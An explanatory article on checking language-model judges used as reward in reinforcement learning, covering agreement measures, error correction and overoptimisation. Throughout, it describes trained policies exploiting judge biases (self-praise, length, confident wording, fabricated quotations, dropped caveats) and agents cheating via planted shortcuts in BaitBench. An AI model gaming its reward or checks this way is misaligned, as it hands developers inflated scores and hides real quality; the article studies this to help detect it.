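# Validating language model judges used as reward, and the errors they share with the models they train

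## How a language model judge supplies reward and how it can be checked

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. For some tasks, a simple program can do the scoring. It compares the final answer to a maths problem with an answer key, or runs code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. There is no answer key for a short story or a reply to a worried patient, so for such tasks developers often have a second language model, the judge, score the outputs and use its score as the reward.

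A judge costs far less than human raters, but its mistakes become errors in the reward used for training. Before relying on a judge, a developer can collect some outputs, obtain an independent standard of quality for them (the ground truth, such as expert ratings or test results) and check how often the judge agrees with it. This check measures agreement only on those outputs, and training then changes what the policy writes. How much that change matters depends on how a training step uses the judge's scores.

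### One training step

Many experiments with judges use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy receives a prompt and writes a group of outputs to it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, had it write eight. Their judge reads the prompt with one output at a time and grades it from 0 to 9. Instead of taking the single digit that the judge prints, they average the ten possible digits, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it, which separates outputs that would otherwise tie. GRPO then turns each score into an advantage:

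advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the eight scores are 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is 2, so the output with a 9 has an advantage of +2, the output with a 2 has −1.5, and the two outputs with a 5 have zero. The algorithm raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in outputs with positive advantages and lowers it in those with negative ones, in proportion to the advantage. It caps how far one step can favour any token. Most versions also penalise the policy for drifting from a reference copy of itself, though Liu and colleagues left this penalty out because it brought no improvement. The process then repeats with the next prompts, for as many as 1,200 steps in Liu and colleagues' runs.

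A judge that adds two points to every score does no harm, because the group mean also rises by two. The policy learns only from score differences within a group, so it learns nothing from a group whose outputs all get the same score. Every token in an output also receives the same advantage, so if a good answer ends with a line of flattery, the algorithm reinforces the flattery along with the answer.

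Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages on questions where nearly all outputs receive similar rewards, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With a judge that only accepts or rejects, an accepted output has an advantage of 1 if the judge accepts four of the eight outputs, but about 2.6 if it is the only one accepted. On a hard question, that one acceptance may well be a mistake. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward, Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

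### How AI feedback became reward

In the older practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compared pairs of outputs, and developers trained a preference model on tens of thousands of those comparisons to supply the reward. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of the human comparisons in *Constitutional AI*. A language model chose the less harmful of two responses according to a short list of written principles, and its choices trained the preference model, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong model could replace human raters in evaluating chatbots, where the verdicts are not used for training. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as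 people agreed with each other. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had an off-the-shelf model rate each output from 1 to 10 and used the rating directly as reward, without a preference model. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 74% of the time.

Lee and colleagues dropped the preference model because it learns from outputs of the early policy and goes stale as the policy changes. A general-purpose judge needs no such training data. An audit of the judge on early outputs can also go stale, but their method doesn't address that separate problem. In one of their experiments, the judge and the initial policy were the same model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a large production model that combines the two roles more closely. For tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek gave up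 separate preference models and instead uses the policy as the judge, training it in both roles at once.

### Kinds of judge

A scoring judge, like the one Liu and colleagues used, grades or gives a verdict on one output at a time. A pairwise judge compares two outputs to the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparing is often easier than grading, and Zheng and colleagues warn that a scoring judge may miss small differences and that its absolute scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model. But pairwise judging requires many more calls to the judge during training. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and the order in which the outputs in a pair appear can change the result. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases. Judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls, while a scoring judge needs eight. Liu and colleagues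 trained mostly with scoring judges because they need fewer calls.

A rubric judge works from a list of weighted criteria and marks each as met or not met. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as the sum of each criterion's weight times the judge's score on it. For a reply to someone with chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising them to call emergency services, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted and 1 for plain language. A reply that meets only the first and last criteria earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. Some developers use one list of principles for every prompt, and others generate a new rubric for each.

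Any of these judges can work with or without a correct answer to compare against. A judge that sees only the question and the candidate answer is reference-free, and on open-ended tasks this is often the only kind available. Judges can make more errors without a reference. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten maths questions, with the answers in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it passed an incorrect answer as correct. Asking it to reason step by step first cut the failures to 6, and showing it a reference solution cut them to 3. This was a small test of an old model. Oddly, GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked directly, but went wrong when judging someone else's answer.

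### Measuring a judge against ground truth

In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 1,000 answers from the policy before training to use as a fixed audit set. Experts find 600 of the answers right and 400 wrong. The judge accepts 570 of the right answers and 80 of the wrong ones.

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts reach the same verdict. Here that is 570 correct acceptances plus 320 correct rejections, or 89%. The judge's pass rate, the share of answers it accepts, is 65%.

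Agreement flatters a judge when one verdict dominates. If 95 of 100 replies are harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with the experts 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportions of verdicts:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that calls everything harmless, chance agreement is also 95% and kappa is 0. For the 1,000 answers, chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53, so kappa is 0.36 ÷ 0.47, or about 0.77. That is respectable by current standards. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gathers ten studies comparing judges with medical experts, with kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 and a median of 0.78.

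Kappa can also be too harsh. Suppose two raters each flag five of 100 replies as unsafe, but only two of the flagged replies are the same. They agree on 94 replies, yet kappa is only 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection. Kappa measures how consistent two raters are with each other, and neither need be right. Jacob Cohen illustrated it with two clinicians sorting patients into diagnoses, as *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* recounts. A developer who has ground truth wants to know how often the judge is correct.

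Two rates measure that more directly. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, here 570 of 600, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 80 of 400, or 20%. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by the difference between the two rates (Youden's J) or by balanced accuracy, which is the same measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In one of their cases, 8.3% of responses broke a safety policy. A judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher plain accuracy than one that caught 76%, but lower balanced accuracy.

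Youden's J also measures how much of the reward signal survives in training, under certain conditions. If the judge rejects right answers at one fixed rate and accepts wrong answers at another, and its errors depend on nothing else, then subtracting the group mean removes its general leniency and leaves the true difference multiplied by J. The judge in the example has a J of 0.75, so it would pass on three quarters of the signal. Gupta and Joshi stress that the errors must depend on nothing else. The policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on some feature of the output, such as a keyword or a format.

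Judges that return grades need other measures. Correlation (Pearson's, or Spearman's if only the ranking counts) shows whether the judge's grades rise and fall with the experts'. A judge that always grades two points above the experts has a correlation of 1 with them but never gives the same grade. For GRPO, this judge would be as good as the experts, because the extra two points cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

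Krippendorff's alpha does penalise that offset. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same grades were assigned to answers at random. It works with any number of raters, and the distance measure can be chosen to suit the scale. Suppose a judge grades three answers 1, 5 and 8, and an expert grades them 2, 5 and 9. Using squared differences, the observed disagreement averages 2/3 and the expected disagreement is 20, so alpha is about 0.97. If only identical grades count as agreement, alpha falls to about 0.29. Alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which distance measure was used, and *Rating Roulette* (2025) chooses one to suit the ratings in each benchmark. Liu and colleagues checked their judges with alpha on 738 examples before training with them.

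The last measure, the AUC, is the probability that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. If three right answers score 9, 7 and 4 and two wrong answers score 6 and 3, the right answer scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. The AUC needs no cut-off between acceptance and rejection, which suits a reward that works by comparing scores.

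Collot and colleagues value the true- and false-positive rates and the AUC because they don't change with the share of wrong answers in the data. This holds only while the wrong answers are of the same kind, and a policy that trains against the judge may start to write a new kind.

### True quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

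judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in a judge's scores, as when it grades the same text 6 on one reading and 7 on the next. It largely averages out over thousands of samples. Bias is a consistent tendency to raise or lower scores for features that have no bearing on quality, such as length, a flattering tone or self-praise. It doesn't average out, because the policy can produce those features more often.

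If, of the eight outputs, the one that scored 9 deserved a 5 and got four extra points for praising itself, then the best output is the one that scored 7. But that output has an advantage of 1 and the self-praising output has an advantage of 2, so the update reinforces self-praise most strongly. In terms of the decomposition, reward hacking is training in which average bias rises while average true quality stays flat or falls. This definition doesn't require the policy to intend anything. It is hard to apply in practice because outside an experiment nobody observes true quality separately from the judge's score. Wang and colleagues get around this by building training runs with a bias of known size.

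The example of 1,000 answers illustrates what a developer would see in such a run. After training, the policy answers the same questions and again gets 600 right. The judge still accepts 570 of these, but the wrong answers have become more persuasive, and it now accepts 300 of the 400 wrong ones.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 600 |
| Right answers accepted | 570 | 570 |
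| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 300 |
| Judge's pass rate | 65% | 87% |
| Agreement with experts on these answers | 89% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa on these answers | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 75% |
| Agreement on the old audit set | 89% | 89% |

The pass rate has risen by 22 points, entirely because the average bias rose from 0.05 to 0.27. Average true quality stayed at 0.60. The audit does not detect this increase because it still consists of the old answers and the judge has not changed.

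Knowing the judge's error rates does not prevent this mistake either. Collot and colleagues give the pass rate as the true-positive rate times the share of right answers, plus the false-positive rate times the share of wrong ones. A developer can use the audit's rates to solve this formula for the share of right answers. Before training, the result is (0.65 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 60%, which is correct. After training, it is (0.87 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75 = 89%, so the developer would report a gain of 29 points on a policy that has not improved. To find the mistake, someone has to run a held-out check by establishing ground truth for the new answers and keeping it away from both the reward and the judge.

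Such a check is only as good as its source of ground truth, which is often another language model. Liu and colleagues used a larger model's grades as their gold standard. Two models share errors when they are wrong together more often than their separate error rates predict. If each is wrong on 20% of questions and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 4%. Researchers have built measures of model similarity based on the excess over that expected rate. Shared errors matter to a check because a judge that shares the policy's mistakes accepts them as correct, and a checking model that also shares them agrees with the judge.

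Researchers hold four views on when a judge can be trusted to supply reward. The most permissive is that high measured agreement with people is enough. Others want the judge tested on the trained policy's outputs, since agreement on older outputs may not carry over. A third group worries mainly about errors that the judge and policy share, which more testing with similar models would miss. The most pessimistic view is that no fixed judge withstands strong optimisation, however well it performs beforehand.

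## The view that measured agreement is enough to trust a judge

On tasks without an answer key, people's judgment defines quality, so a developer can only check a judge against people, who often disagree. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) base their case for replacing human raters on this in *AltRA-Test*. Even careful raters sometimes differ from the majority, so knowing that a judge matches the majority, say, 80% of the time means little without knowing how often a person does. If the judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, this kind of check can't detect any loss from replacing an expert with the judge. Developers already train on experts' ratings, so on this view they have no reason to demand more of a judge.

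The judge is also far cheaper than expert graders. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a piece of work, at a cost of about $86. A run as long as Liu and colleagues' longest would produce 9,600 outputs even with only one prompt per step. At GDPval's rates, grading them would take experts over 17,000 hours and cost over $800,000. Chat replies are quicker to grade than spreadsheets, but real runs use many prompts per step.

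A model is also more repeatable than a changing group of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, point out that people get tired and misread guidelines. Like Omar and colleagues, they are writing about replacing the people who label data or evaluate models. Neither group trains a policy against the judge, so a developer who approves a reward judge on agreement alone is also assuming that the agreement will last through training.

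### A validation step by step

The developer first samples outputs of the kind the judge will score, covering every category that matters. The sample must exclude outputs the developer used to write the judge's prompt, or the result will partly measure how well the prompt fits them. Calderon and colleagues ask for 50 to 100 examples and at least three raters, and Omar and colleagues found that about 100 examples are often enough. A sample of this size is enough to decide whether the judge can replace raters overall, but not to measure rare mistakes.

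People then label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, because experts will apparently endorse a grade they would not have given. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders scored answers to business questions on their own and then looked at the judge's grading. They found 96% of it acceptable or mainly acceptable, but their own scores had come within ten percentage points of the judge's on only 40% of assignments.

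At least two people have to label each output, because the developer also needs to know the human ceiling, the rate at which people agree with each other. It can be surprisingly low. In *GDPval*, experts comparing two pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. When OpenAI had other experts review tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

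Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority vote of human raters to a ceiling set by the agreement between two raters can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose three raters are each right 85% of the time and err independently. Any two of them agree on 74.5% of outputs, and their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A judge that is also right 85% of the time and errs independently agrees with the majority on about 81% of outputs, so it looks better than a rater of the same accuracy. A judge that is right only 78% of the time would agree with the majority on about 74.5% of outputs and look as good as a rater.

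Calderon and colleagues avoid this by leaving out one rater at a time. For each example, they check whether the judge or the left-out person comes closer to the remaining raters, with ties counting for both. They then test statistically whether the judge does at least as well as that person, with a small allowance in the judge's favor because it is cheaper. The judge passes overall if it meets this standard for at least half of the raters. On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with some prompt.

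This procedure needs the same people to label the whole sample. Omar and colleagues drop that requirement. They draw three human labels for each output, replace one with the judge's label, and compare Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement over many random resamplings. By default, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%, with 95% confidence. If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the panel with the judge must stay above 0.56. If they have an alpha of 0.20, the lowest at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, it must stay above 0.12.

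Even if measured agreement is enough to trust a judge, many judges fail that test. Omar and colleagues tested 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and 71 passed when the judge reasoned before answering. With the best of five prompting techniques for each judge, 95 passed, so more than half still failed.

Many papers report less formal comparisons. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, had two people label 120 examples each to check the judges that detected reward hacking. For *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three people checked the same criteria as the automated grader. The last column below gives the judge's rate of disagreement with people divided by people's rate of disagreement with each other.

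| | Judge with people | People with each other | Ratio of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (scores within ten points) | 40% | 46.7% | 1.1 |
| *GDPval* | 66% | 71% | 1.2 |
| Biddulph and Carroll | 88% | 93% | 1.7 |
| *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% | 19 |

*MKA* correctly reports that its grader reaches 96.4% of the human ceiling, but the grader disagrees with people about 19 times as often as they disagree with each other. (The ratio is rough because people hardly ever disagreed.) The criteria are factual, such as whether a computed value is right, so most of these disagreements are presumably the grader's mistakes. In the business study the ratio is close to 1, but the human graders came within ten points of each other less than half the time, so a judge can reach that ceiling by being as erratic as they are.

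Agreement measures also count noise and bias alike, so a judge can match the rate at which people agree with each other while having less noise and more bias than they do. If forty experts rate the training data, their individual biases partly cancel, but a single judge usually scores every output. The judge's repeatability is useful in evaluation, but in training it makes the bias easier for the policy to learn.

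Finally, the developer breaks the result down by category and puts an interval around each figure. Suppose 20 of 200 sampled replies are dangerous and the judge accepts three of them. The measured false-positive rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%. Overall agreement could still be 95% with a narrow interval. The intervals also have to account for any clustering in the examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether comments by two reviewers of the same paper were similar, and computed its intervals by resampling whole papers because pairs of comments on one paper aren't independent.

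### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

A judge with known error rates can still give a usable estimate of how many outputs are good. The example of 1,000 answers already used the correction for this. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true pass rate = (measured pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

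*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. Suppose a developer measured those rates on 100 good and 100 bad labelled outputs, and the judge then accepts 60% of 2,000 new outputs. After correction for the judge's errors, the estimated share of good outputs is (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

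The uncertainty comes from both sets of outputs. Write p for the measured pass rate on n new outputs, θ for the corrected rate, t and f for the true- and false-positive rates, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of good and bad labelled outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the approximate variance as

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] ÷ (t − f)²

In the example, the variance is (0.00012 + 0.00053 + 0.00023) ÷ 0.36, or about 0.0024. The standard error is therefore 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. If the developer had ignored the judge's errors, they would have reported 60% with a narrow but wrong interval of 58% to 62%. Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term, so even with unlimited outputs the margin would fall from 9.6 points to 8.9. To do better, the developer needs more labels or a better judge, because the interval widens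 quickly as t − f shrinks.

The judge's errors distort measured improvements as well as the pass rate itself. When a policy improves from 50% to 60% good outputs, its measured pass rate with this judge rises from 60% to 66%. The measured rate is too high when fewer than 75% of outputs are good and too low when more than 75% are.

All this depends on the judge's error rates being the same for the labelled outputs and the new ones. The study of reviewers estimated the rates from 164 labelled pairs and explicitly assumed that they held for all 65,704 pairs it corrected. The formula also can't recover defects when the judge flags none, because a measured defect rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or below, whatever the judge's error rates. In one batch from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out transactions for customers, the judge reported no defects, but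 human reviewers confirmed 23.

The correction also doesn't change what a policy learns when it is trained with GRPO. It subtracts one constant and divides by another, and doing the same to every reward leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The developer gets a better estimate of the policy's average quality, but the correction doesn't identify which outputs the judge got wrong.

### Checking the judge against tests and answer keys

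A developer can also check the judge against tasks with objective results instead of human ratings. The policy writes answers to maths problems or programming tasks, the judge scores them without seeing the answer key or test results, and the developer measures how well the scores track the results. This is cheap and gives thousands of labels. It also removes the worry that human raters share a prejudice with the judge.

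For a reward judge, the developer should compute agreement within each question as well as over the whole set. Suppose there are two questions with eight answers each, and seven answers are right on the easy question but only one on the hard question. A judge that can only tell which question is hard gives every answer to the easy question an 8 and every answer to the hard question a 3. With a cut-off of 5, it still agrees with the answer key on 14 of 16 answers, with a kappa of 0.75 and an AUC of 0.88. But all eight answers to each question get the same score, so the policy learns nothing from the scores.

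Gupta and Joshi's survey reports that one language model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. However, some of a judge's apparent errors are errors in the tests used as the objective standard. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, 15.3% of programs by base models passed the original tests but failed an extended set, and on inspection only about half of these were wrong.

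The larger difficulty is that the developer wants to use the judge for other tasks. The method assumes that a judge that can tell right from wrong in maths can also tell good from bad in a story or a piece of advice. This is partly reasonable, since checking whether an argument holds together or a claim has support is a general skill. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in how well judges told right answers from wrong ones, even between two subjects of one benchmark. Two judges marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, which has an answer key. The table gives Youden's J for each combination.

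| Judge | Maths, Gemma's answers | Maths, Qwen's answers | Biology, Gemma's answers | Biology, Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.53 |

If a developer had validated Mistral Large on Gemma's maths answers and then used it to judge Gemma's biology answers, it would have done hardly better than chance (the interval includes zero). Both judges also did much worse on Gemma's biology answers than on Qwen's. Favouring a related model could explain this for the Gemma judge, but not for Mistral Large.

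In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates in the correction formula for both models produced a confident estimate that put the wrong model ahead. He recommends measuring J separately for each model before reusing a set of rates, but this removes much of the saving in labels. If accuracy doesn't carry over from maths to biology, a developer has little reason to assume that it carries over from maths to fiction.

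### What developers publish about their graders

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, relies on this assumption in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). For subjective tasks such as creative writing, K2 acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its outputs against several sets of rubrics. The critic first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating it on the current policy's outputs to tasks with verifiable answers, expecting its judgment of subjective tasks to improve as well. These updates keep the critic current with the policy on the verifiable tasks. The description of the critic doesn't report its agreement with human raters on the subjective tasks, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement carried over to them.

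OpenAI also described where the *GDPval* grader fails. It has no internet access, can run only Python code, and handles sounds other than speech poorly. OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable and left them out of the agreement figures, so the 66% applies only to tasks the grader can handle. The company offers the grader as a cheap proxy for experts, not a full substitute. *GDPval* is an evaluation, and a grader used for training would have to meet a higher standard.

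Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the use of judges as reward in a production model. For qualities such as helpfulness, Reflection combined automatic checks, rubrics and reward models that it calibrated to human judgments. It also kept these training runs short and had people evaluate the model regularly, partly to catch reward hacking. One judge still had to be fixed. It scored factual answers on a five-step scale, with a confident correct answer at the top and a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording of the answer, and the policy learned to exploit this. Reflection changed to three outcomes (correct, abstained or wrong) and a stricter judge prompt. The flaw was discovered through training, and high measured agreement would have been a good reason to trust the original judge only if the audit had included answers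 with that kind of wording.

Some researchers test a reward judge on human labels before they train with it. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trains AI agents not to leak private information, checked several candidate judges on 200 held-out comparisons. Untrained models picked the response that people preferred 43% to 52% of the time, which is near chance, and the best trained judge reached 83%. The test is useful for screening out bad judges, because using an untrained model as the judge made the policy worse. It is much less clear whether a difference between, say, 78% and 83% would matter in training.

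Thin validations of judges are easy to find. One is in *BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026), which gave AI agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible test score but fails on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the records of 1,258 runs and decided whether the agent had cheated. They agreed on 93.6% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.87. On the tasks where the data contained no real pattern to find, kappa was only 0.52, because the judges differed on what counted as cheating and what counted as luck. A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them on more than 93% of runs.

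None of these figures involves a person. The human check consisted of 31 annotations, mostly of difficult cases, and 25 remained after Prasad and colleagues excluded unclear ones. Each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25, or 76%, with a 95% interval from about 57% to 89%. This probably understates the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs because the cases were deliberately hard, and Prasad and colleagues call the check a targeted audit, not an estimate of accuracy. The two judges gave the same verdict on 23 cases, but the human disagreed with both on five of those, so five of each judge's six misses were shared. On cases like these, agreement between the judges is weak evidence that either is right.

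*BaitBench* also has an objective measure, the gap between an agent's visible score and its score on the hidden data. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the median gap was 25 percentage points in runs the judges called cheating and half a point in the others. The judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, which weakens this difference as evidence that their labels are correct. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat it as a check that the labels are coherent. A developer who wants independent validation has to hide the objective result from the judge.

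### Agreement for the wrong reasons

A judge may agree with raters without responding to what they care about. If good answers in the audit set tend to be longer, a judge that rewards length will agree with the raters fairly often. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures the intended quality or only something correlated with it.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well simple models could predict which of two answers was labelled better from surface features alone, such as length. The predictions matched 55% to 67% of the labels on five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the set on which Zheng and colleagues had tested GPT-4. Controlling for length can reverse the bias. RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, limited its preferred answers to be no longer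 than the rejected ones, and picking the shorter answer was then right on 59.7% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues then tested seven judges directly on whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. They edited the claims in two ways. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should stay the same. Others changed what the claim asserts, as human annotators confirmed, so the verdict should change. For example, "the drug may help adults with asthma" could become "the drug may help all patients with asthma", which widens its scope, or "the drug helps adults with asthma", which makes it more certain. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the style edits but changed them on only 32% of the edits to meaning. All seven were worse at detecting added certainty than added scope.

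A judge that always gives the same verdict would score 100% on the style edits, so stability under such edits doesn't show that a judge is any good. Many tests of judge bias measure only this stability. The low figure for certainty is the troubling one for developers, because a policy trained with such a judge as reward could drop its caveats and the judge would often not mark it down.

Surface features predict 67% of human votes, but a defender of the agreement view can reasonably reply that this doesn't show GPT-4 relied on them, and that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. Such features are also often evidence of quality, since an answer may be longer because it covers more, and people respond to them too. If the raters favour length, the fault lies in the labels, and a judge that reproduces them is doing what the developer asked. Chen and colleagues accept that a judge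 that misses added certainty may work well where certainty doesn't matter, and their experiment covers only one kind of judgment about one kind of text.

The reply works well for evaluation. As long as longer answers really are better, a judge that relies on length gives mostly correct verdicts, and how it reaches them hardly matters. The reply is weaker for training, because the policy can write longer answers without making them better, and length then no longer indicates quality. The developer can at least check for this problem before training, by reporting how far the judge's agreement exceeds that of a predictor that sees only surface features, and by testing pairs of edits as Chen and colleagues did. But the edit tests cover only the edits someone thought of, and the policy may learn to exploit a feature that nobody tested.

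## The view that a judge must be tested on what the trained policy writes

In the example of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted far more wrong answers after the policy trained against it, but its agreement with experts on the old audit set did not change. Researchers who hold this view therefore want developers to check a judge on the trained policy's outputs.

Much of the evidence for this view concerns reward models, such as the preference models used in older practice. A reward model does the same job in training as a judge that writes out its verdict, so the argument also applies to such judges, although the numbers may differ.

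### The proxy score rises while true quality peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the problem at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and called its scores gold. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest.

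The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the original policy. This is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart. With d for its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

gold gain from best-of-n = d × (a − b × d)

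gold gain from reinforcement learning = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

Some of these findings support the agreement view. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation about equally well, so a check before training would help to predict how high the gold score can get. But a developer who watches only the proxy's score can't tell when the gold score has passed its peak. Penalising the policy for drifting from the original had only the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

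Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the proxy's training data matters, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They found that the best attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons in the training data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 doubles log M, so by this formula it raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a policy. The formula doesn't apply directly to an off-the-shelf judge, which has no such set of comparisons.

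Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, measured against GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard. Correcting for length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

### How training changes the mix of outputs

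Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, state the argument formally. The audit distribution is the mix of prompts and answers on which a developer validates the judge. The policy-induced distribution is the mix that results when a given policy answers the prompts. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the policy before training, the best possible policy has a simple form:

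probability of an answer after training ∝ its probability under the reference policy × exp(reward ÷ β)

A real run stops short of this optimum, but the formula shows how sharply the mix of answers can change. Suppose one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers contains a fabricated quotation, and the judge gives such answers 2 extra points. With a β of 0.25, training to the optimum multiplies their odds by exp(8), or about 2,980, and they come to make up 75% of all answers. Yet an audit set of 100 answers from the reference policy would have had about a 90% chance of containing none of them.

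Such a preference is realistic. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which a strong open reward model favoured fabricated quotations from named officials. They also cite direct experimental evidence that a bias can look small on audit data and large on a policy's own writing. The reward implied by a trained policy correlated only weakly with length on its training comparisons, but substantially on answers the policy wrote itself.

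### A high correlation across models and a low one within a group

Even an audit set that covers the right kinds of answers can mislead if the developer compares the wrong ones with each other. Take a judge whose score is quality plus a bias, with the two independent. The developer audits it on answers from many models, strong and weak. Quality varies a great deal across them, with a variance of 1, and the bias varies little, with a variance of 0.1. Then

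correlation of score and quality = √(variance of quality ÷ variance of score) = √(1 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 0.95

which looks excellent. One policy's answers to one prompt are different. They are all about equally good, so the variance of quality is 0.1, but they differ more in features such as length and self-praise, so the variance of the bias is 1. The correlation is now √(0.1 ÷ 1.1), or about 0.30.

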